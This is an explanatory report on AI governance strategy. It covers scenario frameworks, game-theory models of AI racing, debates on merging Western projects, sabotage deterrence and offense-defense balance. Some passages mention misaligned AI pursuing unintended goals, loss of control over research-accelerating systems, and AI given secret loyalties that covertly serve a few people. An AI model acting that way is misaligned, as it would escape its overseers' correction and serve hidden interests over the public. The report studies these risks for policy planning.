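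4. The analyst revises the plan to deal with those conditions and runs it again.

The result is a plan with low regret across a wide range of futures, and a short description of the futures where it still fails. Decision-makers don't have to assign probabilities at the start. Once they know which conditions matter, they can ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change their choice.

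The data-center numbers can illustrate this last step. Hardening is worth +7 with two actors and −2 with twelve if the AI arrives after the work is finished, and −3 if the AI arrives sooner. A search through the failures would turn up two conditions: many actors, and an early arrival. Let p be the chance that there are two actors instead of twelve, and q the chance that the AI arrives before the work is done. If the two are independent, hardening beats doing nothing when

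(1 − q)(9p − 2) − 3q > 0.

A planner who is sure of having enough time (q = 0) should harden if the chance of two actors is above 22%. If the chance of not having enough time (q) is 50%, the threshold rises to 56%. If q is above 70%, hardening is not worthwhile even for a planner who is certain there will be only two actors. The obvious revision is to start with measures that take a few weeks, such as cutting the number of employees who can copy the weights.

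*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal on the forum LessWrong, explains the method with the board game Othello. In a caricature of scenario planning, experts predict the opponent's most likely moves and plan the whole game around them, so the first unusual move makes their work useless. An analyst using Robust Decision Making would instead test simple rules of play over billions of games. Always turning over the most pieces does terribly, while keeping as many moves open as possible does fairly well until the endgame. The player can start with that second rule and work out a separate one for the endgame.

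### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, proposed a set of configurations in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ask three questions:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, which far outpaces humans and can improve itself? Or will AI stay "bounded and jagged," with impressive but uneven abilities that hit limits for at least a while?
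- Is it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Rivals might steal a model's weights or train a weaker system to imitate it. They will find it harder if the lead depends on chips, data and expertise.
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on adoption and copying?

With two answers to each question, there are eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main task for the United States |
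|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that no rival shares |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Withstand powerful AI in many hands |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide how to use a short-lived lead |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain a long innovation race and push adoption |
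| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into safe, widely shared gains |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Get American systems into use abroad before China's |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

World one resembles an arms race. The United States might need a second Manhattan Project, and would have to choose between one centralized effort and several competing labs. It would guard weights, training data and data centers against theft and sabotage, and tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them. Sullivan and Feldman also consider an agreement with China to hold back while safety work catches up. They expect it to be fragile, since each side would distrust the other and could gain a lot by cheating.

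World three differs from world one only in that copying is easy, so much of world one's plan would no longer work. A single national champion adds little security if rivals can quickly copy what it builds, and investors may stop funding frontier companies whose profits vanish once their products are copied. The government would keep spending on frontier research, because falling behind even briefly would be dangerous. It would also put much more effort into helping computer networks, infrastructure and public health withstand AI-enabled attacks. A deal with China might be easier to reach than in world one, because both governments would fear the technology spreading to rogue states and terrorists.

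In world seven, copying is still easy and China is still racing, but AI stays bounded. Sullivan and Feldman suggest the United States might do best to release safe versions of key systems openly or license them widely. It would also use bodies such as the Development Finance Corporation, which invests government money abroad, to help other countries build data centers and networks with American technology.

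Two worlds where models are easy to copy can therefore have opposite policies on openness. In world three, the United States tries to keep the technology away from irresponsible actors, while in world seven it gives some of the technology away. A planner who knows only that models are easy to copy can't tell which policy to choose.

Sullivan and Feldman expect some priorities to hold in most worlds, with different weights:

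- computing power, including chips, data centers and energy
- robotics and advanced manufacturing
- basic research, skilled people and industrial capacity
- managing the risks of accidents, misuse and loss of control
- the spread of American AI systems abroad
- work with allies and partners

This list gives little guidance, because most of the hard choices are about what to do within each area. For example, spreading American systems abroad means selective access for trusted partners in world two and possibly open release in world seven, so a president could endorse all six priorities and still not know whether to publish a model's weights.

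The advice on using the eight worlds is for officials to pick the one they think most likely and test each proposal against it. They would then look for ways to avoid the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, including ones they consider unlikely. They would also note which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the main assumption behind them proved false. This requires at least rough probabilities for the eight worlds, so officials would still have to forecast the configuration even if they stopped forecasting the arrival date.

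### Other ways of dividing up the future

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, also describe eight futures, which they drafted for RAND and revised after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. The futures differ in whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and in the outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. In "The Wild Frontier," development is spread across many actors, and both the United States and its rivals lose power. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing," one actor is ahead and a war stops development.

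A planner could observe only one of these axes beforehand, the number of leading developers. The other is the result that policymakers want to influence, so a government can't find its own cell and look up what to do. Pavel and colleagues chose the futures for the size of their effects, not their likelihood. They use them to expose assumptions and don't recommend specific policies. In one future, a coalition of democracies comes out ahead, but only because AGI favors neither attack nor defense and the allies manage to restrict their adversaries' access to chips.

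The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, reduced a larger framework to five stories in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). In "Plateau," progress runs into technical limits. In "Big AI," a few companies dominate, and in "Arms Race," the United States and China compete at the expense of safety. In "Diplomacy," a serious AI incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk pushes governments to cooperate. In "Takeoff," AI systems automate their own improvement. The stories can overlap. A few companies could easily dominate during an arms race, and either "Big AI" or "Arms Race" could end in a takeoff.

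In a follow-up, CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators scored more than forty policy options and kept twenty that they thought would do well in all five futures. The most urgent included hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and funding basic safety research. The scores are the evaluators' opinions, not results from a model. CFG also gave extra weight to options that evaluators felt confident about or placed in their top ten, so popularity counted as well as robustness.

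*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes a more systematic procedure. The office's first set of scenarios, from 2023, had five axes with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Staff checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense. That left 13, from which experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

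The new set has six axes: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labor displacement and global cooperation. They cover all three main structural variables. Distribution includes how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, security includes how well attackers can exploit AI, and adoption includes how much autonomy people grant it. In the "Open Frontier" scenario, many developers compete and attack generally outpaces defense. In "Transformation Economy," a few foreign companies take most of the profits, and AI systems do most tasks without a human involved but are generally safe.

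Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose estimates Levin used for the master's degree, sorts plans mainly by political will. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes what to do about AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, depending on who is willing to act. Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which would allow ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for focused safety work. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on the problem, then hands the work to AI systems, even if the transition is rough. Plan D leaves the job to a small team inside a company with limited computing power. A fifth plan, Plan E, assumes even less political will.

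Of the proposed schemes, Greenblatt's gives different people the most direct guidance on what to do. A safety researcher at an indifferent company can start on Plan D today, while a diplomat works toward Plan A. But campaigners are trying to change the level of political will, and if everyone in the field treated today's low level as fixed, nobody would do the work that might make Plan A possible.

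### Where dates and speeds come back in

| Scheme | Axes | Date or speed inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | Superintelligence or bounded AI; catching up easy or hard; China racing or not | How long progress stays bounded; how fast rivals can copy |
| Pavel and colleagues | One leading developer or several; who gains power | AGI arrives, unless something halts or greatly delays it |
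| CFG | Five stories involving pace, concentration and relations between governments | Calendar years in every story |
| Government Office for Science | Capability; distribution; security; adoption; labor displacement; cooperation | Every scenario describes 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Political will | Ten years, one to three years, or two to nine months for safety work |

Greenblatt's lengths of time are compatible with planning by configuration, since the ten years could start in 2027 or 2037. Observers can also measure directly how fast rivals copy a model.

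Sullivan and Feldman's axis for AI progress is more of a problem, because "bounded" has no time limit. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 could reasonably choose world seven, because progress will stay bounded for the coming decade, or world three, because superintelligence is on its way. Those two choices lead to opposite policies on releasing models. To choose between them, the planner has to forecast whether superintelligence will arrive during the period the policy covers. Sullivan and Feldman say that if superintelligence comes within reach, the bounded worlds become irrelevant, and the framework might need a new axis for whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous. People who accept the November 2026 forecasts would probably drop worlds five to eight now.

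A scenario tied to fixed years can also soon stop being the extreme case. In the British office's fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onward. Five months after that scenario appeared, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought something very similar could well come before 2028. A department that tests its plans against the British scenario as the extreme case will allow itself at least a year more than those forecasters think it may have.

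A scenario's story can also become outdated while its configuration is still possible. In CFG's "Plateau," AI models still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks in 2026. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was reporting that AI already surpassed experts in certain domains. Progress could still level off in 2028, and most of CFG's advice for a plateau would then apply, but a reader who had seen that the story was wrong about its first year might well reject the advice too.

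### Too many combinations

Each new yes-or-no axis doubles the number of configurations, so six such axes give 64. The British office scores each of its six axes from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, but it wrote five stories.

People can't write thousands of scenarios, so they leave some out, and which ones they omit affects the result. Of the 32 combinations in the 2023 exercise, 19 were dropped as implausible or incoherent. Another eight passed that test but were voted out. A policy that works in all five published scenarios could still fail, unnoticed, in one of those eight.

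A single crisis can produce more cases than that. The LessWrong proposal considers a Chinese move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes advanced chips. Three versions of the attack and four outcomes for the factories make 12 cases. The American government might or might not have built up domestic chip production, stockpiled chips, or offered residency to TSMC's engineers, and these three possibilities bring the total to 96. That total doesn't include what the Dutch government might do about the machines needed to make the chips.

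Simulation is the natural answer, because a computer can run every combination. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls it one of the most underused tools in AI governance, useful less for prediction than for revealing side effects and how people adapt to a rule. No full Robust Decision Making model for AI governance seems to exist yet. In 2026, the LessWrong proposal's author knew of no computational exploratory modeling in the field and found existing AI scenarios more illustrative than comprehensive. This is only one person's knowledge of the field, and a government or company may have a private model.

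Some published work comes close. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses scenarios from members of the public to search for good combinations of AI policies, but it doesn't look for the strategic conditions under which a national plan fails. Cook and Corlouer's funding model uses random draws, which are also part of Robust Decision Making. They looked for the spending rate that did best on average, whereas Robust Decision Making would also have involved looking for the conditions that make a given rate fail.

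The lack of a model may be due more to uncertainty about the relationships it must include than to limited computing power. Flood planners can start with tested equations for how water moves, but nobody has a tested equation for how China's leaders would react to an American lead in AI. An analyst can vary the equation as well as the inputs, for instance by having China race in half the runs and wait in the other half, but every run will still leave out reactions the analyst never thought of. If several think tanks adopted the same base model, they would also share its mistakes, a risk the LessWrong proposal acknowledges. A rough model would still help find failures, since one plausible failure is enough to show that a plan needs work, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that the plan is safe.

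### What happens next?

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) raises a different problem, which adding more cells wouldn't fix. It argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, check whether each government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests, and explain any case where it hasn't.

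One example is the goal of beating China to AGI. Suppose the United States succeeds, and China is a year behind and now racing as fast as it can. The American government could sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to China, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. The goal of winning the race doesn't determine which of these it should do. Sullivan and Feldman leave much the same question open in world one, where Washington would "face a decision" about whether to stop others from reaching superintelligence.

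Another example is legal liability for AI companies. In the story, a company in 2027 is using an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but it doesn't know whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the company continues, it may lose control of the AI, and if it stops, it loses the lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could still help against other dangers, such as people misusing AI, so the exercise mainly makes supporters of liability specify which danger they want it to address.

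Writing a story can also reveal that steps are in the wrong order. The group wanted their next scenario to include an American-Chinese pause before either country built a superhuman coder. While writing it, they realized that a robust pause would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. So they added an earlier crash program to develop it, and changed their actual policy priorities to match. A cell labeled "both countries agree to pause" wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it doesn't show the order of events.

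Configurations can also change partway through a plan. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence in world two, China would start racing almost immediately, which would turn world two into world one. A government that has prepared separately for each world also needs a plan for a rapid change from one to the other. If guarding the data centers takes a year, the government has to do that work while it is still in world two, where the work seems less urgent.

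The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a story follows only one path, and that readers can't tell which details matter or how confident the writer is in each. Writers may also become too sure of a future simply because they have described it in detail. The group therefore treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement and recommends policies that would also work in many other futures.

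A detailed story usually reintroduces dates as well. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In November, the group moved its forecasts to earlier dates, so governments may have less time to reach the agreement than the story gives them. The reasons for an agreement haven't changed, but the order of the steps may have to, because any step that needs two years of preparation now has to start first or be dropped.

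Planners with limited time could combine the two methods, using a rough simulation to find the few configurations where a proposal fails and writing stories only for those. *AI 2040* took up most of the AI Futures Project's time for a year. Six yes-or-no axes give 64 configurations, so one team working at that rate would need 64 years to cover them all. However, the AI Futures Project thinks that even a one-page scenario is better than none.

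## How does the number of frontier actors change the right strategy?

An agreement between the US and Chinese governments, like the one in *AI 2040*, can work only if they control nearly everyone who could build the most capable AI. Whether they do depends on how many frontier actors there are. In December 2026 the count ranges from one to dozens, depending on how "frontier actor" is defined.

### The count in December 2026

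Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul also counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. New competitors can appear quickly. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

The number of states at the frontier is either two or one, depending on how the frontier is defined. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world bipolar. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of grouped chips that train and run AI models), and China had 15%. But according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American developers have built every model at the very top since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven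 months, with a gap of four to 14 months. A count of developers within six months of the leader would therefore include Chinese companies at some times but not others.

The gap also depends on the task. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding. A week later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% on hacking tests, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. CAISI based its own estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single test with 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wide. Still, a company choosing a coding tool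 in July could reasonably have counted Moonshot as a frontier actor, while someone planning network defenses probably shouldn't have. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

Percentages can understate the gap between the top American and Chinese models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. But at the current growth rate, a model seven months behind a leader with a 27-hour time horizon has a horizon of about seven hours.

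These comparisons cover released models. If American companies keep their best models in-house for three months and Chinese companies release theirs immediately, an apparent lag of seven months is really ten.

Anyone can download open-weight models, and Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Few of the people who download such a model could build the next one, so open-weight models increase the number of potential attackers but not the number of competitors in the race.

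| Who counts as an actor | Number |
|---|---|
| States whose developers have led since 2023 | 1 |
| States with developers less than a year behind | 2 |
| Companies competing for the lead | 3 |
| Companies with competitive models | Dozens, most of them Chinese |
| People who can run a model about four months behind | No practical limit |

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the classic argument for fewer actors. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

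A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, while at µ = 5 the difference in skill between teams can be worth up to five points.

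Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the two sides balance:

s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

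More teams mean less safety because each team expects to win less often, and so to be harmed less often by its own recklessness, while its gain from cutting corners stays the same.

The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

- **Nobody's capability:** 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.
- **Only their own:** 1 − nµ/((n+1)k) if µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) otherwise, where k = en − e + 1.
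- **Everyone's:** 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) if µ is below e. Otherwise, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) to that.

With e = 0.5, so that a rival's success is worth half as much as one's own, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
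| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Going from two teams to five usually raises the risk, often by a lot. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams is usually the better policy, because splitting them would help only in rare cases, and only if the new teams didn't know each other's abilities.

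In this model, it is dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities, because the leader is then only as careful as its lead allows. Its level of care is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. The average margin is µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five.

The number of frontier actors matters for Greenblatt's Plan C, which needs a lead of two to nine months. America's average lead over China falls within that range, but no American company can use that lead for safety work if another is a month behind.

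The model optimistically assumes that a team taking full precautions has no risk of disaster, so a lone team with nobody to race would be perfectly safe. If alignment is hard enough, that assumption is false, and reducing the number of teams improves safety less than the table suggests. The model also assumes that teams can't sign agreements.

### Two countries choosing whether to race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the 2013 model doesn't explain why anyone would invest in racing. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at baseline while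 its rival accelerates has a lower chance of being first, x. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

A country gains from accelerating alone if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. The payoffs to one country are then:

| Choices | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
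| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5 each instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. When c is 3, neither wants to accelerate if the other holds back, but each still accelerates if it expects the other to. The countries then need a way to check that the other is holding back more than they need to change what they want.

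Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real situation is of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, winning the race is attractive, but racing also invites war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to democracy at home. Whether they are right depends on the sizes of the prize and the danger, and nobody has measured either. In the model, though, governments respond to the danger they perceive, so convincing evidence about c could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a problem that inspectors can solve.

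Abraham and colleagues leave games with more players for future work, but their model can be roughly extended. Setting x to 0.25 makes an accelerating country three times as likely to win as a careful rival. If that ratio holds against every rival, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points with two players, 23 with five and 13 with twelve. Each player in a large group therefore has less to gain from cheating, but one cheater is enough to harm everyone. If each player independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 90% with two players and 54% with twelve.

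### What repetition changes

In practice, countries can change pace every year. Let p be the chance that a year passes without AGI. In those years, each country gets C if both are careful, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone. Suppose both also promise to accelerate for good if the other cheats. Abraham and colleagues show that the promise keeps both careful if

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

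With the earlier numbers and c = 1, a single round always ended in a race. If we also set C = 1, D = 0.5 and F = 2, cooperation now holds as long as the chance of AGI in a given year is below about 41%. A median arrival of 2050, like that of the LEAP panel, implies roughly 3% a year, which is far below that limit, so both countries would hold back. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts, at 35–65% before 2028, are around the point where cooperation fails.

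The direction of this effect depends on whether C is larger than D. If racing together is more profitable during the wait, perhaps because both countries get better products sooner, a long wait makes restraint harder to maintain. Technology companies would probably say it is. A government that wants an agreement to last would therefore have to make caution more profitable than racing during the wait, for example by sharing the benefits of existing AI.

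Another RAND game, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives a gloomier result. It also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating dangers such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, and even then the cooperation is mainly on stopping the technology's spread.

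The two games differ on the effect of repetition, which is a good reason not to treat either as a forecast. In one, the hostile act is to work faster, and a rival can respond in kind the next year. In the other, it is to sabotage the rival's program, which may leave the rival too crippled to respond. In both games, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile.

### One Western project or several

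If having fewer teams is safer, the United States and its allies could merge theirs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively rejects this idea.

A merger would mostly end racing among Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Regulation might also reduce racing somewhat without a merger. But competition can help safety, because companies look for flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out this effect, so it probably overstates the benefit of merging.

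Pooling all the West's chips in a single American project could either reduce or worsen racing with China. It should speed up the project and lengthen its lead, which would give it more time to be cautious. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. And a government that created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment.

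It is also uncertain whether merging the projects would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government help, but it would be a more tempting target, so spies would try harder and earlier. It could also give spies more ways in if it employed more people than the separate companies combined. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

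Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell good AI to the public. A single project would lack both checks and be closer to the government, which would make it easier for a small group to keep the best systems for itself or to give AI secret loyalties, so that it covertly serves particular people. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which the first project gains so much from rapid AI progress that it becomes a world government in practice.

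Rules could limit the danger. For example, the central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, while private companies adapt and sell models nearly as good as its own. But companies compete to survive, whereas a monopoly follows such rules only as long as someone can enforce them, which is the strongest point in Forethought's case. It is hard to see who could enforce them against an organization with far better AI than anyone else.

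The conclusion still depends on which danger one thinks is bigger. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and concedes that a higher figure could reverse its conclusion. A merger would also look better if governments proved unable to regulate several companies or protect them from theft, or if China lacked the chips to respond. Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

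Some supporters of a merger think it will happen anyway, because training is getting so expensive. Forethought replies that rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, two projects can split the market and both make money.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a different reason to oppose a single project that aims for an American monopoly on superintelligence. China would try to stop it, and could do so by secretly spoiling a training run or physically damaging a data center. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage alone is supposed to stop either side from trying to dominate the other, whereas in Root's game the sabotage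 takes place.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lays out the argument that China would sabotage an American project to avoid losing its power, and that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. It also separates the prediction that the United States won't build superintelligence alone from the recommendation to bring about a slow, joint advance in which each country can still sabotage the other. Critics had confused the two, but the prediction could be right even if the recommendation is reckless.

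Either conclusion holds only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the fact that large data centers are hard to hide. Satellites can find the buildings, but they can't show what the chips are computing. A project that pulled ahead through better algorithms might look the same from above as one that hadn't.

The number of rivals matters just as much. Two competing countries have only each other to watch, but each of twelve independent projects has eleven opponents, and whoever sabotages the leader may hand the lead to the next in line. Damaging one data center also does nothing about copies of an open-weight model already on thousands of other machines. If only one country could build superintelligence or reach its rivals' data centers, it would have little to fear from their threats.

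*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, disputes the proposal even for two countries. It argues that neither has the means to carry out the threat without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about the other's progress is unreliable, and that no clear line separates ordinary AI development from a bid for dominance. The last problem seems the most serious, because a country that can't tell when the other has begun such a bid might attack too early or wait too long, and a crisis would make both mistakes more likely.

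*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes instead that the United States become able to withstand whatever others do with AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. That advice doesn't depend on knowing how many rivals there are, which is a considerable advantage when the count is this uncertain. Sarah Kreps goes further in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

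Deterrence requires rivals to see each other's progress, but in the 2013 model that makes the race more dangerous. Both can be true because the effect depends on whether the rivals have an agreement. Teams that can't make agreements use the information to work out how little safety they can get away with, while countries that have an agreement can use it to catch cheaters. Inspections are therefore most useful as part of an agreement, and publishing who is ahead without one could do harm.

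### One, two or many

| Advice | One actor | Two actors | Many actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge projects | Already done; limit the monopoly's power | Ends the race but creates a monopoly | Usually lowers the risk, if several remain |
| Agree to slow down | The actor can slow down alone | Each has to verify the other | Nearly everyone has to join |
| Threaten sabotage | Nobody is in a position to | Possible, if each can see the other's project | Too many projects to watch |
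| Guard the leader's weights | Theft creates a rival | Theft adds a third competitor | Theft changes little |

A planner may need more than one column at once. For a treaty in late 2026, the relevant number of actors is two, so that year's US–China talks matter. For rules about corporate safety it is three or more, and for defense against misuse it is "many." If the three American companies merged, the safety regulator would use the "one" column, but the treaty negotiators would still use the "two" column.

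None of these models contains a calendar date. *Racing to the Precipice* gives the same result for a race in 2027 or 2047 if the number of teams, their enmity and the importance of skill are unchanged. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, sorts policy choices by phase, from neither the United States nor China having AGI to both having it. Deterrence needs enough time between a project's discovery and its success, but that period could fall in any year.

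The repeated game from Abraham and colleagues comes closest to a forecast, since its parameter p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the coming year. They keep p fixed but acknowledge that it might fall as research accumulates. If so, two countries could cooperate for years and then start racing as AGI got closer, even if the number of players stayed the same. Lead times also matter, because merging three companies or building an inspection system could take longer than the one or two years that some forecasters now expect to have before AGI.

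## How does the balance between attack and defense change the right strategy?

The harm one frontier actor could do to the others depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, so a planner needs to know this as well as the number of actors. For example, threatening to sabotage rivals' data centers deters them only while data centers are easier to damage than to protect.

### Jervis's four worlds

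The political scientist Robert Jervis sorted military strategy by this kind of configuration during the Cold War. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the problem that many steps a country takes to make itself safer make other countries less safe. Bars on a homeowner's windows don't threaten the neighbors, but the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

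How serious this problem is depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether countries can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. These two variables give four worlds, and the advice for a country that only wants to keep what it has differs between them.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look the same** | Doubly dangerous. Arm as an aggressor would, since attacking may be the best protection. | Keep moderate forces, react slowly, and judge rivals by how much they spend on arms. |
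| **They look different** | Buy defensive forces and watch for rivals buying offensive ones. If attack is far ahead, striking first is still tempting. | Doubly stable. Buy only defenses, because rivals who plan to attack will reveal it by what they buy. |

This advice applies in any year, but it depends on judging the situation correctly. Before the First World War, European leaders thought attack had a big advantage, so they raced to arm and then to mobilize. Jervis thinks they could have been in the doubly stable world if they had understood the weapons they already had.

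AI makes it harder to tell attack from defense. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner, so a rival can't infer much about a country's intentions from its decision to build one. Repairing the flaws is clearly defensive, so a government that wants to protect itself without alarming anyone should fund repairs, even if it also needs the model to find the flaws.

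### How the balance changes with investment

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between attack and defense, which people often treat as a fixed property of a technology, can change when both sides simply invest more. One of its examples is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about.

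Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and neither side's finds affect the other's. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of being one that the defender missed. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

A × (N − D)/N.

For a program with ten flaws, equal effort on both sides gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
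|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders each find few software flaws and rarely the same ones, so better tools help attackers. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the overlap grows quickly and further improvement helps defenders. If AI makes both sides better at searching, software could go through a dangerous period and end up safer than before.

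The model leaves out the new flaws that developers keep adding, and the defender has to find flaws faster than developers add them. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would favor the defender.

### Software and pathogens

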